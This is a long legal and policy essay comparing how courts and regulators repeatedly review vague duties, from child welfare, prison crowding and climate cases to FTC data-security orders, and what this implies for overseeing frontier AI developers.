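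In *Suter v. Artist M* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 that private parties could not sue to enforce the "reasonable efforts" clause of a federal child welfare act. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that the act gave no guidance on how to measure reasonable efforts, and that federal officials could enforce it by withholding money. *High Court Ruling Limits Right To Sue in Foster-Care Cases* (Walsh, 1992) reported that week that several similar suits were pending in other states. In 1994 Congress rejected part of the Court's reasoning about state plans but left this holding in place. It also authorized the federal health department that year to check whether states were conforming with child welfare law.

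The department's Child and Family Services Reviews began in 2001. In each round a state assesses itself, then federal and state reviewers examine case files and interview families, caseworkers and people from the courts. They score seven outcomes for children, such as stable living situations, and seven features of the system, such as staff training. A state that misses any of the fourteen must write a Program Improvement Plan, and can lose money if it fails to carry the plan out. *No States Have Ever Passed the Child and Family Services Reviews* (Abbott, Rendon and Burnszynski, 2025), a brief from the same department, compiles the results.

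| Round | States that passed | Average number of the 14 items met | States that met none of the seven outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2001–2004) | 0 | 5.4 | 44% |
| 2 (2007–2010) | 0 | 4.4 | 80% |
| 3 (2015–2018) | 0 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 4 (2023–2027), first 20 states | 0 | 2.6 | 90% |

Scores appear not to have improved over a quarter-century of reviews, but they are a poor measure of how children fared. Federal regulations require a state to achieve an outcome in 90% of the cases examined in its initial review and 95% in later ones, which could explain some of the fall in scores after round one. In that round, many states failed despite meeting the goals in most of the cases reviewed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Welfare*. The stricter mark doesn't explain why the share of states with adequate staff training fell from 70% in round two to 25% in round three. Abbott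 and colleagues concede that the reviews may be measuring the wrong things. The reviews also have no comparison group, so nobody can tell how states would have done without them.

The paperwork is a clearer reason for doubt. States also file annual progress reports under a related requirement. In a sample from fifteen states, these reports averaged 256 pages, and in the typical section between 41% and 78% of the text repeated the previous year's. The reviews themselves cost the federal government roughly $444,000 to $621,000 per state in the current round, not counting what the states spent. Child support enforcement did better over the same period. Congress tied payments to five simple measures in 1998, and the share of cases with a support order rose from 60% in 2000 to 85% in 2014. But counting court orders is much easier than judging whether a child is safe, so the comparison mainly shows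 that incentives work well on things officials can count.

The federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) now calls its own Child and Family Services Reviews "high-cost, low-value" in a technical bulletin. It offers states an alternative improvement plan with a single measure, the ratio of licensed foster homes to children in care. Every state has joined the wider initiative, according to HHS's *50 States Join A Home for Every Child*, and the agency expects the results to shape a new version of the reviews (ACF's *Child and Family Services Reviews Update*). The new measure is cheap and clear, but a state could also improve its ratio by leaving children in dangerous homes, the kind of failure the old reviews were meant to detect.

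### Crowded prisons in California

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishments, and courts read it as requiring prisons to provide adequate medical care. California had built its prisons for just under 80,000 people and at one point held about twice that many. Prisoners sued over mental health care in 1990 and over other medical care in 2001. In the mental health case, a judge appointed a special master in 1995. In the medical case, the state agreed to a remedial plan in 2002 but failed to carry it out, so the court put prison medical care under a receiver, an official who runs a service on the court's behalf. The special master and the receiver both reported that crowding was undoing their improvements.

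A 1996 statute allows only a special three-judge court to limit a prison population, and only after less intrusive orders have failed. One such court ordered California to reduce its prison population to 137.5% of design capacity within two years, and the Supreme Court upheld the order 5–4 in *Brown v. Plata* on 23 May 2011. Justice Anthony Kennedy stressed that the state could choose how to comply, for example by building prisons, moving prisoners or changing sentences, and that it could ask for more time.

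California regularly reported to the judges on its progress toward interim targets. It sent many people convicted of lesser felonies to county jails instead of state prison, and voters reduced the penalties for some crimes in 2014. The state missed its original deadline, the judges extended it to February 2016, and the prison population fell below the limit about a year before the new deadline. Of the public bodies discussed here, California came closest to doing what its reviewer ordered, probably because anyone could check the prison population. But the limit measured crowding, which was a proxy for the quality of care. In 2025, 35 years after the mental health suit began, the judge put prison mental health care under a receiver as well.

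### Air pollution in the United Kingdom

A 2008 EU directive set a fixed limit on nitrogen dioxide in the air from January 2010. It also placed an open-ended duty on any country that missed the limit, which had to adopt a plan that would keep the period of excess "as short as possible". The United Kingdom missed the limit in 40 of its 43 zones, and ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, sued.

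The UK Supreme Court ordered new plans in April 2015, to be ready by the end of that year. In November 2016 Mr Justice Garnham, in the High Court, ruled the resulting plan unlawful because ministers had relied on optimistic forecasts of diesel emissions and had not aimed for the earliest possible date. He said the duty required the minister to aim for compliance as soon as possible, choose the route that would reduce people's exposure fastest, and make success likely and not merely possible. Ministers produced another plan in July 2017. In February 2018 Garnham found it inadequate for 45 local areas and ordered a supplement. This time he also let ClientEarth return to court without starting a new case.

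Each judgment made the standard more specific, as repeated review should. But with no monitor between rounds, ClientEarth had to wait each time for a finished plan, find its faults and sue. In 2019, nine years after the deadline, 33 of the 43 zones still exceeded the annual limit. Only five did in 2020, when the pandemic cut traffic, and ten in 2021. Newer vehicles must account for part of the improvement, so it is hard to say how much the litigation contributed.

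### Why reviewers hold back

Judges could have gone further in all these cases, but they often had good reasons not to. *Judging as Nudging* (Klein, 2008) sets out the usual objection to enforcing rights to housing or health care in court, that these rights are too vague, costly and complex. A judge who enforced a right to housing in full might have to design the houses, find the money and run the programme. Voters choose governments partly to make these decisions and can remove them for bad ones, but can't remove most judges.

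An order for one group also affects others who need the same money. In Grootboom, the South African Constitutional Court's 2000 housing case, Justice Yacoob wrote that the people living on the sports field were no worse off than thousands who had stayed in the shacks, and that a special order would put them ahead of the rest. Those others were not in court to argue their side. Supervising a budget always raises this problem, which is why judges often set the required outcome and let the government decide how to spend, as the Dutch Supreme Court did in its 2019 Urgenda judgment on greenhouse gas emissions.

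Judges also lack information. Yacoob declined to define a minimum level of housing that every state must provide, although the United Nations committee on economic and social rights had adopted such a concept. He pointed out that the committee had developed it "over many years of examining reports by reporting states", and that his court had nothing comparable. This supports the earlier argument for requiring reports as evidence, even where the reviewer has little power.

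Klein identifies a drawback of judicial restraint. A court that defers to the government gets results when the government is willing to act. When the government does nothing, the court must either dictate the details after all or give up, so its protection is weakest where people most need it.

### The experimentalist answer

Some American legal scholars have argued that courts can avoid this choice by supervising how an institution learns. Dorf and Sabel (1998), in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, propose that local bodies should be broadly free to set goals and choose their methods. In exchange, they would have to report their results to a central agency, which would compare the bodies and base its standards on the best performers. Courts would check whether the agency had collected and shared the lessons, so judges would no longer have to decide what an ideal agency would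 have done. Dorf and Sabel thought this form of government was already emerging in nuclear safety, community policing and child protection.

Sabel and Simon (2011), in *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State*, argue that the approach suits problems where nobody can calculate the risks in advance and officials have to discover a policy's aims while carrying it out. In earlier work they gave a special role to lawsuits based on "destabilization rights", which are rights to shake up an institution that has persistently failed and that ordinary politics has not corrected. The court's finding of breach would end the old arrangement, and the parties would negotiate a new one and keep revising its measures.

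Klein applies the theory to rights such as housing and health care. A court would require the government to consult the people affected, including the poorest, measure its progress, and adopt practices that had worked elsewhere. The content of the right would develop as this process was repeated. For Grootboom's community, the court might have ordered each province to report how many people in crisis it had housed, then asked the slower provinces why they had not copied the faster ones.

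Klein acknowledges a gap in the theory. Judges can use it to decide what procedure to require, but if the procedure works properly and people still live in shacks, judges must again either impose a view of what the right requires or withdraw. She adds that even a good system can't go much beyond what the public is willing to support. Sabel and Simon accept that their approach depends on trusting front-line officials with discretion, and that critics doubt such officials can be held to account.

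The child welfare reviews are a discouraging test of the experimentalist design, which they resemble on paper, with national goals, state plans and regular measurement. An experimentalist could fairly reply that a pass mark no state reaches doesn't show which states are doing better, and that a plan to fix fourteen items at once is unlikely to show which change worked. Both faults lie in the measurement and could be corrected, but federal and state officials had 25 years to do so.

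### When supervision should end

Critics most often complain that structural injunctions last for decades and turn judges into administrators. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Plata*, objected that the judges had in effect made policy for a whole prison system based on their own predictions.

*Horne v. Flores* (2009) is the Supreme Court's fullest answer to the question of when courts should stop supervising a public body. The duty was again open-ended. A 1974 federal statute requires states to take "appropriate action to overcome language barriers" in schools. Families in Nogales, Arizona, sued in 1992, and in 2000 a judge found that the state's funding for pupils learning English bore no rational relation to the cost of teaching them. Years of funding orders followed, and in late 2005 the court threatened fines starting at $500,000 a day. State officials asked for relief from the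 orders, arguing that circumstances had changed.

The Supreme Court sided with them by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the lower courts had focused too narrowly on whether Arizona had increased that funding, and should have asked whether it was now complying with the statute by other means, such as a new teaching method and better management of the Nogales schools. He held that continuing to enforce the old order is improper once a state has put a lasting remedy in place. He warned that long-running orders bind officials elected later, and that some officials welcome an order because it wins their department money. His opinion built on the Rufo standard of 1992, under which courts may modify an order when circumstances change significantly. Justice Stephen Breyer replied in dissent that the lower courts had already considered the changes. The trial judge ended the supervision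 in 2013.

Alito's distinction between the aim and the measure is useful whatever one thinks of the result in Arizona. A reviewer who sets a target, such as a prison population or a funding level, has to keep checking that meeting the target still means meeting the duty. If it doesn't, a body can satisfy the duty and remain under supervision, or hit the target and leave supervision too early. Congress tried a different safeguard for prisons in the 1996 statute, which lets a state ask to end an order after two years and requires the court to agree unless it finds that the violation is continuing. The court has to look at the facts again, but prisoners must also prove their case repeatedly.

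### Agencies that promise to learn

American environmental agencies have tried the same approach without waiting for a court to find a breach. In adaptive management, an agency that is unsure how its actions will affect a river or a species states its goals, acts, monitors the results and adjusts. The ecologist C.S. Holling and his colleagues developed the idea in the 1970s. A National Research Council committee later divided it into eight steps, from defining the problem to an evaluation that informs the next round. In the most ambitious versions, the agency designs its actions as experiments, for instance by testing different treatments on small plots before choosing one.

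Ruhl and Fischman (2010), in *Adaptive Management in the Courts*, examined court decisions on whether agencies kept these promises. They found that judges often endorsed adaptive management enthusiastically but were frequently unimpressed by how agencies carried it out. Many agencies practised what they call "a/m-lite", a diluted form closer to improvised contingency planning than to deliberate learning. They advise agencies not to use adaptive management to avoid burdensome procedures, and they ask Congress for more money and clearer standards. They think even the diluted form can work and survive a court challenge if agencies design it with more discipline.

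The main lesson they draw for courts is that an agency must show that its plan will meet the legal requirements, however carefully it designs its procedure for adjusting the plan. For example, in a 2007 case about the delta smelt, a small endangered fish in California, federal officials had approved the operation of huge water pumps on the understanding that a working group would watch the fish and recommend changes if numbers fell. A federal judge found the approval unlawful because the group could only meet and advise, and nothing obliged anyone to reduce the pumping.

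## What changes when the regulated party is a private firm

An official reviewing an AI company would do much the same work as a judge reviewing a housing department. But a company has competitors, trade secrets, constitutional rights against the state, the option of moving abroad, and owners who expect a profit. Some of these differences justify stricter review than a public body gets. Others limit what a reviewer may demand, at least in the United States.

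### Voters and profits

Judges held back in cases such as Grootboom mainly because voters elect governments to decide how to spend public money. The public doesn't elect an AI company's board, so that reason doesn't apply. A reviewer who tells the company that its filter is too weak overrules a business decision rather than a democratic one, so review of a firm can be stricter in this respect.

Elected officials can also agree to court orders that bind their successors, which takes decisions away from voters. *Saving 60(b)(5)* (Kelley 2015) describes how David Dinkins, the mayor of New York, resisted a lawsuit over health benefits for the partners of gay and lesbian city employees until a few days before the 1993 election. He then agreed to a court order requiring the city to provide them, lost the election, and left his successor to find the money. An AI company's chief executive who accepts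 years of review also binds later managers, but doesn't take a decision away from voters.

The democratic objection still applies to the reviewer, so the authority for strict review has to come from a statute. California's legislature replaced the duty of reasonable care in the vetoed SB 1047 with a duty to publish and follow a framework. An official who used reviews under the new law to enforce a duty of reasonable care would be overriding elected lawmakers, even if the company deserves little deference.

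A company has a financial reason to test less than the public would want, because each extra week of testing delays revenue and most of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. Public bodies don't always cooperate either, but they can gain from supervision. Kelley quotes a jail administrator who recalled that he and his colleagues complained loudly about federal judges but "secretly smiled" as they used court orders to ask for bigger budgets. A company usually pays for its own review and gets no budget from it, so a reviewer should expect less help and check more of what the company says. But profit also makes a company easier to influence, because it will probably improve its safety work if poor work costs it more, whereas a province without land can't build houses however much a judge threatens it.

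### Two Dutch climate cases

Dutch courts have applied similar open-ended duties to a state and to a company. In the first case, the environmental foundation Urgenda sued the Netherlands over its greenhouse gas emissions. The Dutch Supreme Court (2019) held that the state had to do "its part" against dangerous climate change, because the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life and the right to private and family life. The court said that politicians should in principle decide how large that part is, and that courts can set a minimum only in clear-cut cases.

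The judges thought this case was clear. In a 2007 scenario from the UN's climate science panel, developed countries cut emissions by 25% to 40% between 1990 and 2020, and governments endorsed that range at successive climate conferences. The Netherlands had aimed for 30% until 2011, when it lowered its target to the 20% that the EU had adopted. It argued that it could catch up after 2020 but didn't explain which measures would achieve this. The court therefore held the state to 25%, the bottom of the range, and left the choice of measures to the government.

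The court's review was restrained, but it still required the state to give reasons. The Netherlands lost partly because it couldn't justify departing from a figure it had once accepted. According to International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)*, the case added to the pressure for climate laws and measures already under way. Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25% below their 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic.

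In the second case, Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, won an order in 2021 requiring Shell to cut the net emissions of its group's activities by 45% between 2019 and 2030. On 12 November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order but confirmed that Shell has a duty of care to limit its emissions. The judges said that what such a duty requires depends on how serious the danger is, how much the company contributes to it, and how much the company can do to reduce it. By these measures they expected more of Shell than of most companies.

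Shell argued that only the legislature could balance the interests involved. The judges disagreed because no legislature had declared that obeying the existing climate rules was enough. They also rejected Shell's claim to the deference that the European Court of Human Rights shows to states. They said that deference concerns the review of government policy, and that national courts don't have to show the same restraint when they protect these rights. Shell therefore got less deference than a state would on the question of democratic mandate.

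Yet Shell, unlike the state, did not have to cut emissions by a set percentage, because the judges found too little scientific agreement on a figure for a single oil company. For developed countries, governments had accepted a range. The lack of agreement mattered most for the emissions from customers burning Shell's products, which make up the great majority of the total.

The judges saw no threatened breach over emissions from Shell's own operations and the energy it buys. Shell had publicly committed to halving these emissions between 2016 and 2030, and had cut them by 31% by the end of 2023. Both sides agreed that the commitment went further than the 45% claim. Milieudefensie pointed out that Shell had weakened its targets before, but the judges didn't think this made a breach likely.

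Milieudefensie's lawyer, Roger Cox, says the appeal judges used a broad test to find the duty and then a much narrower one to decide what it required, according to Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Hoogste rechter buigt zich over historische Klimaatzaak van Milieudefensie tegen Shell*. He thinks they should have treated the scientific scenarios as a range and picked a figure within it, as the courts did for the state in Urgenda. The objection has some force, but states had repeatedly endorsed the Urgenda range for countries like the Netherlands, and nobody had endorsed one for oil companies.

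The Dutch Supreme Court heard the Shell case on 22 May 2026. According to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), the Advocate General, who advises the court, is expected to publish an opinion by early 2027, and the court is expected to rule in the second or third quarter of that year.

The appeal judges had to predict in 2024 whether Shell would keep a promise due in 2030, which is awkward for a court that sees a case once. An annual reviewer could wait, and act as soon as the company dropped its plan. Repeated review would be useful here, where a court is sure that a duty exists but can't quantify it, yet neither Dutch court ordered any reports.

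### Information, competitors, exit and fines

Citizens can usually ask a government department for its records, and legislators can question its officials. Companies owe outsiders much less disclosure. Sabel and Simon observe that in pollution control, the information regulators need belongs to firms that have many incentives to withhold it. They still think the experimentalist approach suits both food companies and school systems. That is plausible if reviewers have stronger powers to demand information from firms than from public agencies. Reviewers should also be more careful about publishing what they get from firms, because competitors could use a company's test results, a risk that a housing department does not face.

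**Competitors make a company easier to judge.** Comparing the Dutch state with Belgium means allowing for different industries and weather. Five AI developers that sell similar models to similar customers are much easier to compare, and a reviewer can ask one of them why it skipped a test that the other four run. This favours stricter review, though comparison may not reveal carelessness that all five share.

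A company can also use competition as an excuse for not acting. Shell argues that other companies would sell the oil and gas if it stopped, and that a duty on it alone would harm its competitive position, according to Milieudefensie's account in Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak*. The Netherlands had made a similar argument about other countries, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected it because every reduction helps. The appeal judges in Shell's case were more receptive, noting that Shell could meet a target by no longer reselling fuel that others had produced, and that other traders would then take over the sales. Courts differ on this, and on 25 June 2026 a Paris court held that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions its customers produce, according to Sarliève (2026), *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*

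The excuse is stronger for AI in one respect, since a developer that holds back a dangerous model may only lose customers to a rival whose model is just as dangerous. A lawsuit can't solve this because it binds one company at a time, whereas a regulator can give every developer the same finding in the same month.

**A company can leave the country whose courts oversee it,** which the Dutch state can't do. Shell moved its headquarters to London in 2022, citing its share structure and taxes. The move didn't end the Dutch case, but a regulator may still worry that strict review will drive companies away. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by tying duties to where a company's customers are instead of where its headquarters is. The EU's AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based, so a company that wants to escape it has to give up European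 sales. This protection is weaker for a model that a company uses only internally, because the company can move that work abroad without losing customers.

Fines work better on companies than on government departments. When a court fines a department, taxpayers pay, and they often include the people the law was meant to protect. Shareholders pay a company's fine and can replace the managers responsible. A regulator can also stop a company from selling a product, whereas a judge can hardly close a state's child welfare service. Both differences support stricter sanctions for firms, but fines have to be large enough to deter them. SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company covered by the framework duty. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15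 million, whichever is higher.

### One order for an agency and its contractor

In South Africa's Black Sash case, a court divided reporting duties between a public agency and a company working on the same task. The South African Social Security Agency paid about 17 million welfare grants, and in 2012 it hired a company, Cash Paymaster Services, to deliver them. The Constitutional Court held in 2013 that the agency had awarded the contract unlawfully, but let the contract continue so that payments wouldn't stop. The agency later told the Court that it would take over the payments by the end of March 2017, and in 2015 the Court ended its supervision. Weeks before the deadline, the agency wasn't ready and had no lawful way to pay the grants, so the Black Sash, a human rights organization, took the case back to the Court.

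On 17 March 2017 the Court extended the contract for a year and resumed supervision. The minister and the agency had to report under oath every three months on how they would pay the grants once the contract ended, what they had done so far and what they would do next. They also had to report any material change immediately. Independent experts, working with the state's Auditor-General, evaluated their progress.

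The company, by contrast, had to keep paying the grants, protect the recipients' personal data, and file an audited statement of its income, costs and profit within 30 days of the contract's end. The agency then had to have that statement independently checked. The Court had explained in 2014 that a company performing a constitutional function for the state can't simply abandon it, and that the public was entitled to scrutinize any profit from an unlawful contract.

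The payments continued, but the agency was late again. In March 2018 the Court let the company keep making cash payments for six more months, after which its role ended. The Court also ordered the minister to pay a fifth of the legal costs herself, so that taxpayers would not bear that part. Cash Paymaster Services went into liquidation in 2020, while its profits were still in dispute. Recovering money from a company can therefore be difficult, because the company can cease to exist before anyone has settled what it owes.

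The Court matched each report to what the party controlled. The agency chose the payment system and had to report often on its plans, while the contractor carried out a fixed task and accounted once for the money. A frontier developer is a company, but it resembles the agency because it designs the system and decides when it is safe enough. It also earns the profit. A court following the same logic would require regular reports on plans and a financial account, though the account would matter less where no public money is involved.

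### Changing an order against a company

Repeated review eventually requires somebody to change an earlier demand. American courts used to make this much harder for companies than they now make it for public institutions. In 1920 the country's largest meatpackers settled an antitrust case by agreeing to a consent decree, a court order whose terms the parties negotiate, that kept them out of the grocery business. Ten years later they asked to enter it because the market had changed. In *United States v. Swift* (1932) the Supreme Court refused, saying that only "a clear showing of grievous wrong" caused by new and unforeseen conditions would justify a change.

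Kelley explains that the Court treated negotiated decrees like contracts, which judges hesitate to rewrite. It was more willing to change orders imposed after a trial. In 1968, for example, it let the government seek tougher terms against a shoe machinery company because the existing order had failed to restore competition. The early cases therefore distinguished between negotiated and imposed orders as well as between types of defendant.

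*Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992) concerned a consent decree under which a Massachusetts county had promised a new jail with one prisoner per cell. When the number of prisoners grew, the sheriff asked to put two in some cells. The Court replaced the "grievous wrong" test for such cases with a two-step test. The institution must first show a significant change in the facts or the law. It must then show that the change makes the decree substantially more onerous, unworkable because of unforeseen conditions, or harmful to the public interest. A reform decree is a poor match for a contract because it affects many people who never agreed to it.

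Several appeals courts then extended the flexible test to private parties. One applied it in 1993 to a newspaper delivery workers' union, and the federal appeals court in Washington used it in 1995 for the decree that had broken up AT&T. Others kept the stricter test for ordinary commercial disputes. The gap between public and private parties has narrowed but not closed, and *Horne v. Flores* probably widened it again in 2009 by making it easier for public bodies to end supervision. Kelley thinks *Horne* went too far. He would require a lasting remedy before a court ends an order, and would let courts try out changes when new policy ideas emerge.

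Democratic change is the best reason for giving a public body more flexibility, and an AI company can't invoke it. But holding a company to an old demand to keep a certain filter protects nobody once users have found a way around it. The reviewer should be able to relax such demands and equally able to add new ones. For AI developers, this flexible test is better than either the strictness of *Swift* or a test that releases them from their obligations too easily.

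### Compelled speech

A legislature can order a government department to publish almost anything, but a company has a right under the First Amendment to the US Constitution not to speak, and a compulsory report is a form of speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts generally uphold a law that makes a business give customers factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement reasonably serves a legitimate purpose and isn't unduly burdensome. Many other compelled statements face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive because the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

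Two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, matter most for periodic reports. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General twice a year on whether and how their terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and to give figures on how they enforced those terms. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court held that the parts about these categories probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies describe their views on controversial kinds of speech using categories the state had chosen. California agreed in a 2025 settlement not to enforce those parts.

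*NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks earlier, concerned a California law to protect children online. Before launching a service that children were likely to use, a business had to assess in writing how it might harm them, including by exposing them to harmful content, and plan how to reduce the risks. It had to review the assessment every two years and give it to the Attorney General on request, which is close to repeated review of an open-ended duty. Although the assessments didn't have to be public, the court upheld an injunction against the requirement because it made companies judge which lawful content might harm children and then act as censors for the state.

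The court said, however, that a duty to measure certain risks of a service and disclose them to the government might be acceptable. It objected to the kind of risk involved, which was exposure to speech that the state disliked. A report on how often a model helps testers with a nerve agent looks much closer to the acceptable kind, as does a report on whether outsiders could steal the model.

The boundary is still uncertain. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended, pending appeal, a California law requiring companies to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. It declined to suspend a companion law on reporting emissions. The court gave no reasons, but the result fits the idea that requirements to report measurements are less vulnerable to legal challenge than requirements to give opinions.

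An AI transparency law has also faced a court challenge. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued, claiming the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued. Because this is an early ruling on a law about training data, it gives limited support to defenders of safety frameworks. No court appears to have ruled on a First Amendment challenge to SB 53 or its counterparts in New York and Illinois.

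Those laws probably have a better chance than the social media law did. They concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and a developer chooses its own words in its reports. But language models produce text, so a company could argue that a report on dangerous biological answers is a report on its views about speech. A careful regulator would ask how many attempts to get past the filter succeeded in a test, and would avoid asking whether it is harmful for a model to discuss pathogens.

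### Inspections and trade secrets

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects business premises and records too. Los Angeles used to require hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement by five votes to four. The Court said that a business must be able to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before it faces a penalty for refusing. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but the Court had recognized only four: selling liquor, dealing in guns, mining, and running a car junkyard.

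AI development isn't on the list of closely regulated industries, and a court might hesitate to add an industry with so little history of regulation. This makes little difference to a scheduled report, since the company has plenty of time to object. It matters more for proposals to station officials in developers' offices, which would probably need the company's agreement or a warrant unless courts treated frontier AI as closely regulated.

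Regulators may be able to get a warrant to inspect an AI developer without suspecting a violation. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court required workplace safety inspectors to get a warrant when a business refused them entry, but they could get one by showing that they had chosen the business under a general, neutral plan. A published schedule for periodic review that treats every developer alike is such a plan.

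Trade secret protections limit what the government can do with the information it collects. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker had given health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that disclosing the data could be a taking of property, requiring compensation, if the company had submitted it under a legal promise of confidentiality. The company had no such claim if the law had already given notice that the agency might disclose the data. A reporting statute should therefore specify from the start what officials will publish.

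A state may not be able to publish a firm's trade secrets even if it clearly warned the firm beforehand. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, because manufacturers would have lost valuable secrets and received little in return beyond permission to keep selling. SB 53 avoids most of this risk by letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, provided they describe and justify the redactions as far as they can. However, this means the company makes the first decision about what the public may not see.

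### The European position

European law gives companies similar rights but lets regulators go further. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, and judges balance it against other public aims. In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice has long held that a company must answer factual questions but need not admit to a violation. In a 2015 case about Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, the court accepted that the Commission could inspect business premises without a judge's prior permission, because judges could review the inspection afterwards. *Patel*, by contrast, requires that a business have the chance to seek review before it is penalized for refusing an inspection.

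EU and American law differ more on compelled reports. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess each year how their services affect matters such as civic discourse and the protection of children, and to pay for an independent audit. The Ninth Circuit would probably reject parts of that law. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and request changes, and it obliges officials to protect trade secrets. A developer that sells in both markets may therefore have to tell the Commission things that California can't make it disclose. An American regulator could learn from whatever becomes public.

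### Firms doing public work and governments using AI

The division between firms and public bodies is less clear than the cases suggest. Cash Paymaster Services was a listed company's subsidiary, but the Court gave it constitutional duties because millions of people depended on it for food. An AI company whose model helps a government decide who gets welfare may be in a similar position. So might one whose product becomes hard to replace, though a court would need more evidence than the product's popularity.

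Governments also buy and build AI, which gives them safety duties of their own. Under an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, federal agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects and keep monitoring it. The agency can then be the party under review and the developer its contractor, as in Black Sash. The agency can require reports from the developer through the contract, which raises fewer First Amendment problems when the reports concern the work the agency is paying for. The main risk is that the government becomes too dependent on the company to criticize it. The EU's AI Act leaves a gap by excluding systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which may include some of the most dangerous.

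### Reviewing the company with the biology model

For the company with the biology model, the Dutch cases suggest starting with a request for reasons. If every other developer brings in outside testers and this one doesn't, the reviewer can ask it to explain the difference, just as the Netherlands had to explain its lower target. Unlike the Netherlands, the company can't cite voters in its reply. But if developers and scientists haven't agreed on how many successful attacks a filter may allow, a reviewer who picks a number will struggle to defend it. It would be better to ask the company for a dated plan, with test results at each review showing whether the plan is working.

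The reviewer should check whether the company keeps its commitments. The appeal judges relied on Shell's promise but had no way to revisit it, and the South African court ended its supervision because the agency promised to be ready. Supervision shouldn't end or become less frequent until the company has done what it promised for at least one new model.

American law mostly affects how a reviewer can demand information. The reviewer can ask for measurements and records in writing, give the company time to object, and say in advance which parts will stay confidential. The reviewer can still ask hard questions about whether the filter works. But the law makes surprise visits difficult, and those may be the best way to find out what a company does between reports.

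## What repeated review has achieved with private firms in other industries

Regulators have applied vague duties to private firms for decades, in industries as different as banking and oil drilling. Each of the five regimes in the table combines such a duty with recurring review. None of the regimes was set up as an experiment, so it is hard to separate the effect of review from the effects of other changes at the time. A few studies of banks and factories isolate the effect of review better.

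| Regime | The duty | The cycle |
|---|---|---|
| US data security orders | Run a "reasonably designed" programme to protect personal data | An outside assessor reports every two years, usually for 20 years |
| US banking | Avoid "unsafe or unsound" practices | An examination every 12 to 18 months, and standing teams at the largest banks |
| UK offshore and nuclear safety | Reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable" | A full review at least every five years offshore and every ten for nuclear sites |
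| Australia's social media age limit | Take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts | Demands for information whenever the regulator chooses |
| EU Digital Services Act | Take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks | A risk assessment and an independent audit every year |

### Data security orders in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, polices data security under an old statute against unfair and deceptive practices. When it finds that a company has been careless, it usually negotiates a consent order, under which the company promises to run a reasonable security programme and hires an outside assessor to report on it. Breaking the order can bring large fines, which the FTC usually can't impose for a first violation of the statute.

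LabMD, a medical testing company, refused to settle with the FTC. In 2005 its billing manager had installed a file-sharing program that exposed the data of 9,300 people, according to National Law Review's *Vague FTC order addressing data security struck down*. A security firm found the exposed file and told LabMD, hoping to win a contract. The FTC eventually ordered LabMD to assess its risks, design reasonable safeguards, oversee its vendors and adjust its security programme after testing it, according to National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit vacates FTC LabMD order*.

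In June 2018 a federal appeals court threw the order out. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligence was an unfair practice, but objected that the order prohibited nothing and held the company to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness", in the words of Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018) quotes the judges as writing that the order told LabMD to overhaul its security but said "precious little about how this is to be accomplished".

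The judges also imagined how enforcement would go. The FTC would complain that LabMD lacked some safeguard, experts would disagree about whether a reasonable programme needed it, and a judge would have to decide. The same dispute would follow over the next safeguard, until the judge was in effect managing the company. Repeated review adds requirements in much the same way, but an expert agency adds them, and the company hears about each one before it faces a penalty. The case concerned an agency's order, so a legislature can still write a vague duty into a statute. Even so, an American regulator that wants to punish a company for ignoring a finding should make the finding specific. From 2019 the FTC's orders named particular safeguards, such as encryption and yearly staff training.

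Facebook did settle, but its assessments failed in a different way. A 2012 order required it to run a comprehensive privacy programme, which it hired the accounting firm PwC to assess. A personality quiz app collected data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never used the app, and its developer passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this in December 2015. PwC's assessment for the two years to February 2017 nonetheless concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively, and the public version does not mention the episode. Much of an assessor's job under these orders was to check controls that the company had chosen against the company's own description of them. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, criticized the assessments for relying on what managers said.

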